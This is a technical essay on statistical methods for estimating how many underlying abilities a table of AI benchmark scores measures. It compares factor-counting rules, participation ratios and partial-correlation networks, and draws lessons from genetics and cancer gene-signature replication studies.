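In 1960 the psychologist Henry Kaiser proposed keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means that each factor kept explains more variance than a single standardised benchmark. The rule keeps 19 factors in the panel of unrelated benchmarks, which has no real factors. Adding models doesn't fix this, because with 1,000 models the noise eigenvalues would range from 0.47 to 1.73, and about 47 of the 100 would still exceed 1.

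In the scree test, from 1966, the analyst plots the eigenvalues in order and looks for a gap between the large and small ones. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, call this a subjective search. In the unrelated panel, the only obvious gap comes after the 19th eigenvalue, because the rest are zero.

Another common rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance. The unrelated panel needs about 13 components to reach 80% and about 15 to reach 90%. This rule also goes wrong when the correlation matrix is exact. If one general factor makes all 100 benchmarks correlate at 0.56, the first eigenvalue is 56.4 and the other 99 are 0.44 each, so reaching 90% takes 78 components. Nearly all of them describe variance that belongs to individual benchmarks. The rule is reasonable for compressing a table, but it is a poor measure of how many properties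 the benchmarks share.

### Parallel analysis

John Horn's parallel analysis, from 1965, compares the eigenvalues with those of random data of the same shape. Dobriban and Owen describe a popular version that shuffles the real data:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real table.
2. Shuffle each column separately, so that each benchmark keeps its scores but they belong to random models.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled table, and repeat the shuffling, typically 19 times.
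4. Keep the first factor if its eigenvalue is larger than the first eigenvalue of every shuffled table.
5. Compare the second eigenvalue with the second eigenvalues of the shuffled tables, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

With 19 shuffles, a table of unrelated benchmarks has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a spurious factor. Horn originally compared each eigenvalue with the average from random data, which would produce a spurious factor in nearly half of such tables.

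Dobriban and Owen cite a 1986 simulation study of five methods that found parallel analysis consistently accurate, though about 65% of its errors were overestimates. But it will miss weak factors when there are few models. In large tables, its cut-off for the first factor approaches the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur noise range, so a factor has to pass the detection threshold described earlier. The group of six benchmarks that correlate at 0.5 is right at that edge, and parallel analysis would usually miss it with 20 models.

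### How a strong factor hides the next one

Shuffling a column removes its correlations but keeps all its variance, including the part from the general factor. This makes the shuffled tables too noisy to be a fair comparison for the second factor. Dobriban and Owen call this effect shadowing.

Parallel analysis can miss a real second factor in a panel of benchmarks. Suppose that all the benchmarks correlate at 0.68, except for a group of 28 that correlate with one another at 0.79. With 20 models, the second sample eigenvalue is about 4.2. After the general factor is removed, noise produces eigenvalues only up to about 3.4, so the group stands out. But parallel analysis compares the 4.2 with the second eigenvalue of a shuffled table, which is around 9, so it stops at one factor. At these correlations it would miss a group of any size, because the second sample eigenvalue never gets much above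 4.5.

Dobriban and Owen propose three changes, each building on the one before:

- Deterministic parallel analysis calculates the upper edge of the noise range directly from the variances of the columns. This gives the same answer every time and was 10 to 15 times faster than shuffling in their tests, but it doesn't prevent shadowing.
- The deflated version subtracts each factor once it has accepted it, then recalculates the cut-off from the variance that is left.
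- The version they call DDPA+ also raises the cut-off, so that it accepts a factor only if the data can estimate it reasonably well.

One test of deflation used simulated tables with 500 samples, 300 variables and two real factors. Without deflation, the method began to miss the weaker factor when the other was about five times as strong. With deflation, it still found both, but it slightly overestimated the number of factors on average and its estimates varied more.

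The higher cut-off in DDPA+ has a simple derivation. Write $\sigma$ for the estimated strength of a factor and $\theta$ for its true strength. Let $c_1$ be the cosine between the estimated and true positions of the models, and $c_2$ the cosine between the estimated and true loadings. The squared error of the estimated factor is $\sigma^2 - 2\sigma\theta c_1c_2 + \theta^2$, while leaving the factor out gives an error of $\theta^2$. Keeping it therefore helps only if

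$$\sigma < 2\theta c_1 c_2.$$

For a single factor in equal noise, this works out to a population eigenvalue above 8.9 in the 20-model panel, compared with 3.24 for detection. A group of benchmarks that correlate at 0.5 would need 17 members to reach this higher threshold, compared with six for detection. The squared cosine between the estimated and true loadings would then be at least 0.56, so the estimated loadings would show fairly well which benchmarks belong to the group.

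The methods gave very different counts when Dobriban and Owen applied them to real data on 9,730 genetic variants in 1,043 people from 51 populations. Parallel analysis gave 212 factors, the deterministic version 122, the deflated version 1,042 and DDPA+ four. The deflated version reached 1,042, the maximum possible with 1,043 people, because each time it removed a factor, the cut-off fell below the next one.

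Dobriban and Owen acknowledge that four is probably too low, since plots of the components showed clear clusters in at least the first eight. They think deflation failed mainly because people cluster by population, which breaks the assumption of independent samples. AI models cluster by developer and base model, so I expect deflation to be risky for score tables too.

### Penalties and eigenvalue ratios

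Economists often use criteria that Jushan Bai and Serena Ng published in 2002. These add a penalty for each factor to a measure of the variance that the factors leave unexplained. One version chooses the number of factors $k$ that minimises

$$\ln V(k) + k\,\frac{n+p}{np}\,\ln\frac{np}{n+p},$$

where $V(k)$ is the average squared residual after removing $k$ factors. In the 20-model panel the penalty is 0.169 per factor, so an additional factor has to remove at least 15.5% of the remaining variance. The leading noise direction in the unrelated panel removes about 10%, and the criterion correctly chooses zero factors.

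However, the Bai–Ng criterion works only if the analyst limits the search to about 15 factors. Beyond that, so little variance is left unexplained that its logarithm falls faster than the penalty rises. At 19 factors the unexplained variance is exactly zero and the criterion is minus infinity. The criterion is less prone to shadowing than parallel analysis because it compares each factor with the variance still unexplained. It would still narrowly miss the group of 28 benchmarks, whose factor removes about 14% of the variance left by the general factor.

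Seung Ahn and Alex Horenstein's 2013 method divides each eigenvalue by the next one and takes the position of the largest ratio as the number of dimensions. In the unrelated panel, the 20th eigenvalue is zero, so the method counts 19 dimensions. If the analyst caps the count below 19, the basic version picks a more or less arbitrary number within the cap, and it can't return zero.

A general factor causes a different problem. In the example with the group of 28, the three largest population eigenvalues are 69.2, 2.4 and 0.32. The first ratio is about 28 and the second about 8, so the method estimates one factor. It would miss the group even with an unlimited number of models.

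### The participation ratio

The participation ratio gives an effective number of dimensions without a cut-off:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals $k$. For a correlation matrix the eigenvalues add up to $p$, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries. The formula then simplifies to

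$$\text{PR} = \frac{p}{1 + (p-1)\,\overline{r^2}},$$

where $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation between benchmarks. The participation ratio of a correlation matrix is therefore just another way to express how strong the correlations are on average.

For 100 unrelated benchmarks, the population participation ratio is 100. With 20 models, chance correlations between benchmarks have an average square of 1/19, which reduces the sample participation ratio to about 16. A common approximation for $n$ models and $p$ benchmarks, $np/(n+p)$, ignores centring and gives 17.

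The participation ratio also doesn't count shared factors. When a single general factor makes every correlation 0.56, the participation ratio in the population is 3.1, and it drops to 2.14 if every correlation is 0.68. Raising the correlations within a group of 28 benchmarks from 0.68 to 0.79 adds a second factor, but the ratio falls to 2.08 because the average correlation rises.

Noise in the scores raises the participation ratio, whereas having too few models lowers it. If each benchmark has a reliability of 0.8, attenuation lowers the correlations from 0.56 to 0.45 and raises the participation ratio from 3.1 to 4.8. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes both biases in measurements of AI models' internal representations. Noise varied by a factor of 700 between the models it compared, so differences in the participation ratio could just reflect differences in noise. The paper's remedy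 is to split the data into two halves and use the covariances between them, because the noise in the two halves is independent.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, developed a more general correction. They show that, for large tables with rows and columns of similar overall size,

$$\frac{1}{\text{observed PR}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{rows}} + \frac{1}{\text{columns}} + \frac{1}{\text{true PR}}.$$

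The "true" value here is the value for a table with unlimited rows and columns, so the benchmarks are treated as a sample from a larger pool. If the evaluator cares only about the benchmarks in the table, the term for columns drops out.

The bias arises because the usual calculation multiplies some scores by themselves, and the square of a chance deviation is always positive. The corrected estimator averages only products of scores from different rows and different columns, which requires at least four rows. If an evaluator runs every benchmark twice, the estimator can also take the two factors in each product from separate runs, which removes the bias from independent noise.

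In a simulation with a true dimensionality of 50, the corrected estimates stayed close to 50 across a wide range of table sizes, with a small bias in very small tables. For brain recordings from mice, macaques and humans, whose true dimensionality is unknown, the estimates changed little as Chun and colleagues reduced the number of images or recording sites.

For the 20-model panel, though, the correction would be unstable. If we treat the 100 benchmarks as fixed, an observed value of 16.7 implies a true value of 100, but 16 implies 80 and 17.5 implies 140. When the observed value is close to the number of models, a small error in it greatly changes the estimate. A low dimensionality is easier to estimate because $1/n$ is then a small part of the total.

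The theory also assumes that rows and columns are independent random draws. Models from the same family are not independent, and nobody picks benchmarks at random from a defined pool. The estimator can handle missing scores if the gaps are unrelated to which models and benchmarks the table contains. That condition is doubtful when developers choose which results to publish.

### The effective number of tests in genetics

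A study that tests 100 genetic variants for a link with a disease needs a stricter significance level than a study that tests one. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by 100, which is too strict if many variants are correlated. Geneticists therefore use eigenvalues to estimate an effective number of independent tests, and divide by that instead. An evaluator who compares open and closed models on each of 100 benchmarks has the same problem.

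*A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* gives two well-known formulas. Cheverud and Nyholt's is

$$1 + (p-1)\left(1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\lambda)}{p}\right).$$

Li and Ji's method adds up a contribution from each eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 1 or more contributes 1 plus its fractional part, so 3.4 contributes 1.4. A smaller eigenvalue contributes its own value.

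Suppose that 100 tests consist of 50 identical pairs, with no correlation between pairs. There are 50 independent tests, and the eigenvalues are fifty 2s and fifty 0s. Li and Ji's formula and the participation ratio both give 50, but Nyholt's formula gives 99. Nyholt's formula simplifies to $1 + (p-1)(1 - \overline{r^2})$, so it depends on the same average squared correlation as the participation ratio. That average is only 0.01 here, because only 50 of the 4,950 pairs of tests are correlated.

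This fits a criticism in *Challenges and recommendations for conducting epidemiological studies in the field of epilepsy*, which describes Nyholt's method as still conservative when variants are moderately correlated. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* found that Li and Ji's estimates agreed well with simulations. But their formula is discontinuous, so an eigenvalue of 1.99 contributes 1.99 while an eigenvalue of 2 contributes only 1. With 20 models, sampling noise moves the eigenvalues by much more than 0.01. For the unrelated panel, Li and Ji's formula gives about 28 dimensions and Nyholt's gives about 95.

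Other geneticists count the components needed to explain a chosen share of the variance. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* uses 90%, while *Feasibility and application of polygenic score analysis* uses 99.5%. In the unrelated panel, these thresholds would give 15 and 19 components.

The estimated count also varies between samples. *CNV-association meta-analysis in 191,161 European adults reveals new loci* found 8.2 genetic measurements per effective test in a cohort of 2,930 people, but a median of 13.8 across 33 batches from another study. The researchers used the first figure because it gave a stricter significance level. That choice makes sense for avoiding false positives, but when estimating how many properties a set of benchmarks measures, neither a high nor a low estimate is similarly safe.

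### BigCodeBench: 29 dimensions, eight or two

Sha and Zhao calculated the participation ratio for 22 benchmarks and suites, mostly from tables of individual test items, and got values from 1.2 to 33. They compared each value with the noise baseline $TN/(T+N)$ for $T$ items and $N$ models, the formula that gave 17 for the unrelated panel. The values were between 1.5% and 81% of the baseline, with a median of 21%, so the tables are far more structured than random ones.

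BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical programming tasks, has one of the highest participation ratios: 28.9 with 153 models, against a baseline of 134.9. But when Sha and Zhao compared its components with those of 100 shuffled tables, only eight passed the 95th percentile, and the eighth was just 3% above its shuffled counterpart.

Sha and Zhao then tested whether the components replicated by randomly splitting the models in half 50 times and comparing the components from each half. The average correlation between halves was 0.86 for the first component, 0.69 for the second, and below 0.5 for each one after that. They conclude that two or three dimensions are reproducible, although the evidence is stronger for two than for three. Three components were enough to reproduce the models' overall ranking almost perfectly.

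The number of models explains very little of the gap between 29 and two. Chun and colleagues' formula, with the tasks treated as fixed, implies a participation ratio of about 36 with an unlimited number of models. Sha and Zhao got almost the same figure, 35.4, by fitting a curve to smaller samples of models. For a table of 300 tasks and 50 models, the formula predicts 19.8, and Sha and Zhao measured 19.7. The correction works well here, but it moves the estimate further from two, the number of components that replicate.

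A better explanation is that pass/fail results on single tasks are noisy. In simulated pass/fail tables with a known number of factors, the participation ratio was 1.5 to 8 times too high. Sha and Zhao also applied a correction for pass/fail scoring, which lowered the BigCodeBench figure to about 16. They therefore use the participation ratio as a quick screening measure and an upper bound rather than a count of abilities.

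They report three of the counting rules side by side for four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Participation ratio | Parallel analysis | Eigenvalues above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 3 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 6.2 | 3 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 7.9 | 4 | 27 |
| BigCodeBench | 28.9 | 9 | 43 |

The participation ratio isn't always an upper bound. For BFCL, it is below the number from parallel analysis because one direction accounts for 81% of the variance, which keeps the ratio low however many weaker factors exist.

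How the analyst centres the scores matters even more. Sha and Zhao subtract each task's average. Subtracting each model's average instead changes the BigCodeBench figure from 28.9 to 4.4, and subtracting both gives 62.3. Subtracting each model's average removes most of its general ability, so it makes sense that the variation left after subtracting both averages is spread over more directions. The three benchmarks they checked kept the same order under all three methods, but the gap between BigCodeBench and BFCL shrank from a factor of 19 to a factor of 1.4 when they subtracted only the models' averages.

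The choice of models can also matter. MMLU-Pro has a participation ratio of 6.8 with 47 models and 20.8 with a different set of 118. Most of the increase probably comes from differences in which models the two sources included or how they collected the answers. Sha and Zhao suggest that more models reveal more dimensions, but by Chun and colleagues' formula, going from 47 to 118 similar models should raise the ratio only to about 7.5.

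Split-half replication is the most direct of these checks, since it tests whether the same direction turns up in different models. Its weakness is that each half has only half the models, which would be 10 in the 20-model panel. The general factor would still have a correlation of about 0.95 between halves, but the factor for the group of 28 benchmarks would have an expected correlation of only 0.31. An analyst who required 0.5 would reject a real factor. The opposite error is also possible, because closely related models in both halves can make a peculiarity of one family look like a replicated dimension.

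### One factor, and perhaps a second

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the organisation's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first component explains about half the variance, and its weights are all positive and fairly even. Under parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest were consistent with noise.

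The second component has positive weights on agent benchmarks, such as OSWorld, and negative weights on some vision and advanced mathematics benchmarks. The five highest-scoring models on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence that models' general capability partly reflects developers' decisions to work on many skills at once, rather than a single underlying ability.

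Before the analysis, Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, with more weight on the closest. It included models with as few as eight scores, so some rows could consist largely of filled-in values. These values add no new information about a model, and they make similar models look even more similar. If a Claude model's nearest neighbours are other Claude models, this could strengthen a component that separates Claude from the rest. A fair parallel analysis would delete the same cells from the shuffled data and fill them by the same method.

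Shadowing works in the other direction. The first component takes up about half the variance, so ordinary random data are roughly twice as noisy as they should be for judging the second component. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Repeating the analysis with deflation on a smaller table with no gaps would help to settle this.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also used parallel analysis and found a single factor in its table of 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The factor explains 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loads on it above 0.76. Because the table has many more models than benchmarks, this is strong evidence for a general factor in that table.

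This result is weaker evidence that there are no other factors. Under Horn's original method, a second factor counts only if its eigenvalue exceeds about 1.3. The nine eigenvalues after the first add up to at most 2.5, so a second factor would need more than half of the remaining variance. Other versions of parallel analysis use a lower threshold, but ten benchmarks still leave little room for group factors.

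In the same paper, scores on an image version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle test of abstract reasoning, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. The test may measure something different from those benchmarks, but the comparison used at most ten models, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.7.

### What each rule counts

The table below applies the rules to 20 models scored on 100 unrelated benchmarks, and to an exact population matrix in which one general factor makes every pair of the 100 benchmarks correlate at 0.56.

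| Rule | What it counts | 20 models, unrelated benchmarks | Exact matrix, one general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues above 1 | Components with more variance than one benchmark | 19 | 1 |
| 90% of variance | Components needed to summarise the table | 15 | 78 |
| Parallel analysis | Factors that stand out from shuffled data | 0 in 95% of panels | 1 |
| Bai–Ng criterion | Factors that remove enough of the remaining variance | 0, or 19 with no limit on the search | 1 |
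| Eigenvalue ratio | Factors before the steepest relative drop | 19, or an arbitrary number below a set limit | 1 |
| Split-half replication | Directions that recur in separate sets of models | Usually 0 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | How evenly variance is spread over directions | 16 | 3.1 |
| Nyholt | Independent tests, for setting significance levels | 95 | 69 |
| Li and Ji | Independent tests, for setting significance levels | 28 | 45 |

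## Partial-correlation networks and their replication in gene expression research

A count of dimensions doesn't show which benchmarks belong together. Biologists face the same problem with genes, and many draw networks that join two genes only if they remain related after accounting for all the others. These networks use partial correlations. To compute the partial correlation between two benchmarks, we predict each one's scores from the remaining benchmarks, then correlate the two sets of prediction errors.

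Suppose that in the population algebra and coding correlate at 0.8, coding and reading also correlate at 0.8, and algebra and reading correlate at 0.64. The partial correlation of algebra and reading, given coding, is

$$\frac{0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.8^2)}} = 0.$$

Coding accounts for the whole relationship between algebra and reading, so the network links each of them to coding but not to each other.

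### Why the inverse matrix contains the partial correlations

With more benchmarks, the inverse of the correlation matrix gives all the partial correlations at once. If $\Omega$ is the inverse, then

$$\rho_{ij} = -\frac{\Omega_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Omega_{ii}\,\Omega_{jj}}}.$$

The formula is easiest to derive for normally distributed scores, whose probability density depends on a model's scores $x$ only through $x^{\top}\Omega x$. If we fix every score except those on benchmarks $i$ and $j$, the remaining second-order terms come only from the 2 × 2 block of $\Omega$ for those benchmarks. That block is therefore the inverse of their covariance matrix given the other scores. Inverting a 2 × 2 matrix swaps its diagonal entries and reverses the sign of the off-diagonal ones, which produces the formula.

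In the example,

$$\Omega = \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 & 0 \\ -2.22 & 4.56 & -2.22 \\ 0 & -2.22 & 2.78 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For normal data, a zero off the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix means that the two corresponding variables are independent given all the others. *Functional Splicing Network Reveals Extensive Regulatory Potential of the Core Spliceosomal Machinery* (2014) uses this fact to build a network of genes.

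### Two estimators for small samples

When there are more benchmarks than models, the sample correlation matrix has no inverse. Schäfer and Strimmer shrink the matrix before inverting it. *Enhanced construction of gene regulatory networks using hub gene information* explains that their software, GeneNet, treats the resulting partial correlations as a mixture of chance values and real links. GeneNet chooses links to limit the share that are false.

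Shrinkage changes what the partial correlation measures. An intensity of 0.5 would halve the correlations in the example to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.32. The partial correlation of algebra and reading would then be $(0.32 - 0.16)/(1 - 0.16) = 0.19$ instead of zero, because coding would appear to predict the other two less well than it does, and only part of its influence would be removed. This would happen even if the shrinkage were applied to the exact population matrix.

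The other estimator is the graphical lasso, which Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, made practical with a fast algorithm. It could handle 1,000 variables in about a minute. The method chooses the inverse matrix $\Theta$ that maximises

$$\ln\det\Theta - \operatorname{tr}(S\Theta) - r\sum_{i,j}|\Theta_{ij}|,$$

where $S$ is the sample matrix and $r$ is a penalty set by the analyst. The first two terms measure how well $\Theta$ fits the data (they are the normal log-likelihood, up to constants). The last term charges for every non-zero entry, and it sets many entries to exactly zero.

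*Dependence Modeling in Ultra High Dimensions with Vine Copulas* (2017) points out that the penalty also solves the problem of the missing inverse. If the sample has no variance in a direction $v$, such as algebra minus coding plus reading in the three-model table, then adding $t\,vv^{\top}$ to $\Theta$ leaves the second term unchanged, while the first term grows like the logarithm of $t$. Without a penalty, the fit would improve without limit as $t$ increases. The penalty eventually grows in proportion to $t$, which is faster than the logarithm, so the best $t$ is finite.

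With 20 models, the graphical lasso's results depend heavily on the penalty $r$. The method puts two benchmarks in the same connected cluster only if a chain of sample correlations larger than $r$ in absolute value joins them. With 100 unrelated benchmarks and $r = 0.5$, about 120 correlations would exceed the penalty by chance, typically joining most of the benchmarks into one cluster. An even chance of correctly getting an empty network requires $r = 0.75$, which would also remove most real correlations of 0.5.

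### P-values after shrinkage

When models outnumber benchmarks, testing a partial correlation is much like testing an ordinary one. The main difference is that each benchmark held constant removes one degree of freedom, which leaves $k = n - 1 - (p - 2)$. For $n = 20$ models and $p = 100$ benchmarks, $k$ is −79 and the test is meaningless.

Bernal, Soancatl-Aguilar and colleagues (2022), in *GeneNetTools*, worked out a replacement for shrunken partial correlations. With shrinkage intensity $w$, these can't exceed $1 - w$ in size, so a value of 0.15 is near the maximum at an intensity of 0.8 but small at 0.2. Dividing by $1 - w$ puts the values back on a scale from −1 to 1. If the shrunken partial correlation is zero in the population, the rescaled value $y$ has the distribution of an ordinary correlation, but with a different $k$, which Bernal and colleagues estimate by maximum likelihood.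 The test statistic is then

$$t = y\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{1-y^2}},$$

with $k - 1$ degrees of freedom. They also provide confidence intervals and a test for whether a link differs between two datasets. In simulations with 100 variables and 30 to 100 samples, the comparison test separated real differences from false ones better than DiffNetFDR, an existing method, and it improved with sample size.

The test's hypothesis concerns the shrunken partial correlation. In the algebra and reading example, this is 0.19 although the true partial correlation is zero, so a significant result doesn't quite establish a direct link. The distortion fades as the sample grows, because the shrinkage intensity falls.

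An analyst also has to allow for the number of tests. Bernal and colleagues compared gene networks in two strains of mice, using 10 mice from one strain and 11 from the other. Among 223 genes, they found 848 links that differed at the 5% level. But 223 genes form 24,753 pairs, and a 5% test would flag about 1,240 even if no link differed. They mention that four proteins known to vary between the strains correspond to genes in the list, but this is not very surprising because the list includes at least 193 of the 223 genes.

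### How a general factor fills the network

Sparse networks rest on the assumption that most pairs of variables have a partial correlation of zero. This is plausible if each gene directly affects only a few others, but not if every benchmark reflects a general factor, such as one unobserved ability. The other 98 benchmarks would predict that ability well but never perfectly, so each pair would still have a small partial correlation.

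When all $p$ benchmarks correlate at $r$, every partial correlation is

$$\frac{r}{1 + (p-2)r}.$$

When every pair of benchmarks has correlation $r = 0.56$, the partial correlation between any two is 0.36 with three benchmarks, 0.10 with ten and 0.01 with a hundred. The links weaken as benchmarks are added, but all 4,950 links among a hundred benchmarks remain. On the exact population matrix, the graphical lasso would link every pair at a penalty below 0.56 and no pair at a penalty above it.

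The same formula shows why a missing link between two benchmarks is not good evidence that they measure different things. If five deception benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.5 and with nothing else, their partial correlations are 0.2. With 20 such benchmarks, they would be 0.05. Each new deception benchmark lowers the partial correlations among the others because it accounts for some of what they share.

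Partial correlations have an advantage over ordinary ones, as the earlier panel of ten categories with ten benchmarks each shows.

| Population value | Same category | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Partial correlation | 0.094 | 0.002 |

Accounting for the other benchmarks removes nearly all of the general factor and leaves the categories plainly visible, but the partial correlation of 0.094 is hard to estimate. An evaluator would need about 560 independent models for one such link to reach twice its standard error in the ordinary test, and more to allow for testing 4,950 pairs.

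### Separating hidden factors from direct links

A better remedy is to model the hidden factor explicitly. In the one-factor model, with loadings $\ell$ and benchmark-specific variances $\Psi$, the inverse covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \Psi^{-1} - \frac{\Psi^{-1}\ell\,\ell^{\top}\Psi^{-1}}{1 + \ell^{\top}\Psi^{-1}\ell}.$$

The first part is diagonal, so it contains no links. The second part has no zero entries, but it has rank one (a single non-zero eigenvalue).

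Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2010), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, generalised this. They write the inverse as $A - B$, where $A$ is sparse and holds the direct links, and $B$ has low rank and holds the effect of a few hidden variables. To estimate both, they minimise

$$-\ln\det(A-B) + \operatorname{tr}\big(S(A-B)\big) + \gamma\sum_{i,j}|A_{ij}| + \delta\operatorname{tr}(B),$$

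subject to $A - B$ being a valid inverse covariance matrix and $B$ having no negative eigenvalues. The penalty weighted by $\gamma$ removes links from $A$. The one weighted by $\delta$ adds up the eigenvalues of $B$, which pushes the smaller ones to zero and so limits the number of hidden variables.

Their *Rejoinder* (2012) to commentators restates the conditions. Hidden variables must be few compared with the observed ones, and the observed variables must form a sparse network once the hidden ones are known. The consistency proof also needs technical assumptions that keep real links distinguishable from absent ones. Finally, each hidden variable's effect must be spread over many observed variables. A published *Discussion* (2012) of the paper explains that this last requirement is needed because some matrices are both sparse and low in rank, so the data can't determine which part they belong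 to.

A general factor across 100 benchmarks easily meets the last condition, but a deception factor shared by only five doesn't. An analyst could describe this factor as ten direct links among the five benchmarks or as a second hidden variable, and both fit the population matrix exactly. The description the software reports then depends on the two penalty weights.

The method also does not reduce the noise in the correlations that remain once the general factor is removed. Benchmarks in the same category then correlate at 0.34, while chance correlations with 20 models have a standard deviation of 0.23. Some real links would stand out, but so would many false ones.

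### How many patients a stable gene list needs

Gene expression research has tested how well such structure replicates. Researchers measure how active each gene is in a tissue sample, often to find a signature, a set of genes whose activity predicts a patient's outcome. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2004) noted that two early breast cancer signatures, with 456 and 231 genes, shared only 17. It showed that choosing different patients from a single dataset would have produced many different gene lists that predicted outcomes equally well.

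Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated how many patients studies would need for their gene lists to agree. They ranked genes by their correlation with outcome and treated each measured correlation as a true value plus sampling noise. Fisher's transformation makes this noise nearly normal, with variance $1/(n-3)$ for $n$ patients. In one breast cancer dataset, the true correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.07, while the noise with 100 patients has a standard deviation of 0.10. Breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients each for two lists from separate groups of patients to share half their genes.

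Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany also compared measured lists with the true one in *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012). Across six cancer datasets, it took around 1,000 patients for a measured list of the top 1% of genes to match about half of the true list. They found that agreement on the top of a ranking is much more fragile than agreement on the order of a typical pair.

The same calculation applies to benchmarks. Suppose the true correlations between 100 benchmarks, on Fisher's scale, are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. If an evaluator uses 20 models to pick the 50 most correlated of the 4,950 pairs, about a fifth of those picked will be in the true top 50. With 200 models, about two thirds will be. These estimates are rough because they treat errors in different pairs as independent.

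Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, tested the prediction on eight pooled breast cancer datasets with 1,372 usable samples. Kim repeatedly drew random groups of patients and selected the 100 genes most strongly associated with survival in each. Lists from groups of 100 patients shared 1.3% of their genes on average, and lists from groups of 600 shared 16.6%. Two random groups of 600 from this pool share about 260 patients, so the overlap between lists from separate groups would probably be lower.

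However, the signatures' predictions agreed far better than their gene lists. With 100 training samples, different signatures made the same prediction for 83% of new patients, and with 300 samples they did so for 95%. Many genes carry the same information, so it hardly matters which ones a signature uses. The predictions were still often wrong, and the lowest average error rate Kim obtained was 35%. Similarly, two evaluators could choose quite different "core" benchmarks and still rank models almost identically, but their agreement would not be evidence that either had found the right groups of benchmarks.

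### Random gene sets that predict cancer outcomes

Researchers often argue that a biological mechanism matters in cancer because a gene signature of that mechanism predicts survival. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested this argument with signatures that should have been irrelevant. In data from 295 patients, survival was significantly associated with signatures of laughter after a meal, social defeat in mice and the part of the body skin cells come from.

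They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Only 18 of the 47 beat at least 95% of their random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. Of the random sets with more than 100 genes, over 90% were significant predictors.

The explanation is one dominant axis of variation, cell proliferation. Venet and colleagues built an index of it from the 1% of genes whose expression correlates most closely with that of PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells, in healthy tissues. In the tumours, 58% of all genes correlated with this index. Adjusting for it removed most of the association between the published signatures and survival. To check that the adjustment hadn't just damaged the data, they repeated it with the index values shuffled among patients, and the associations remained. Deleting the known cell-division genes from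 a signature did not remove the influence of proliferation, because many other genes also correlated with it.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three irrelevant signatures had fairly weak effects and that Venet and colleagues tested them in only one group of patients. It argues that a random signature would fail in other groups. That is a fair point about the three examples, but Venet and colleagues repeated the main comparison in a second group of patients, where at most 31% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random ones. If proliferation drives survival in both groups, random signatures that track proliferation should predict survival in both.

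The problem isn't universal, though. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports a similar test of more than five million random signatures. Of these, 1,138 predicted outcomes in three groups of patients, but none of those worked in a fourth. A random set's performance depends on the strength of the dominant axis, so researchers in each field need to measure their own baseline.

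With benchmarks, the baseline is likely to be high. If every pair correlates at 0.68, the average of any five benchmarks correlates with the average of any other five at

$$\frac{5 \times 0.68}{1 + 4 \times 0.68} = 0.91.$$

If five tests of honesty predicted five tests of harmlessness at 0.91, an evaluator would learn nothing specific about honesty. The evaluator should compare that result with results from randomly chosen sets of five, as Venet and colleagues did, instead of with zero. Leaving out the obvious capability benchmarks wouldn't remove the general factor, since the remaining benchmarks also reflect it.

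### Pooling many studies

Co-expression networks link genes whose activity rises and falls together. Ballouz, Verleyen and Gillis (2015), in *Guidance for RNA-seq co-expression network construction and analysis*, assessed such networks using 1,970 samples measured by RNA sequencing. They checked whether genes with the same known function tend to be linked, and scored this with the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. The pooled network scored about 0.71.

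They recommend more than 20 samples per experiment to match microarrays, an older technology, and suggest thousands for a "gold-standard" network. A panel of 20 models is close to the first figure but far below the second. They also found that the most connected genes differed considerably between the two technologies, because the measurement noise is correlated in different ways. Benchmarks that share a question format or an automated grader could become false hubs for the same reason.

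Battle and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation of recount3 RNA-seq data improves inference*, applied the graphical lasso to a much larger collection of 95,276 samples from 966 studies. Adding studies steadily improved how well the network fit new samples, with diminishing returns. For blood and the central nervous system, most of the gain came from the first 15 to 20 studies. The networks still missed most known relationships between genes, but the links they included were fairly reliable.

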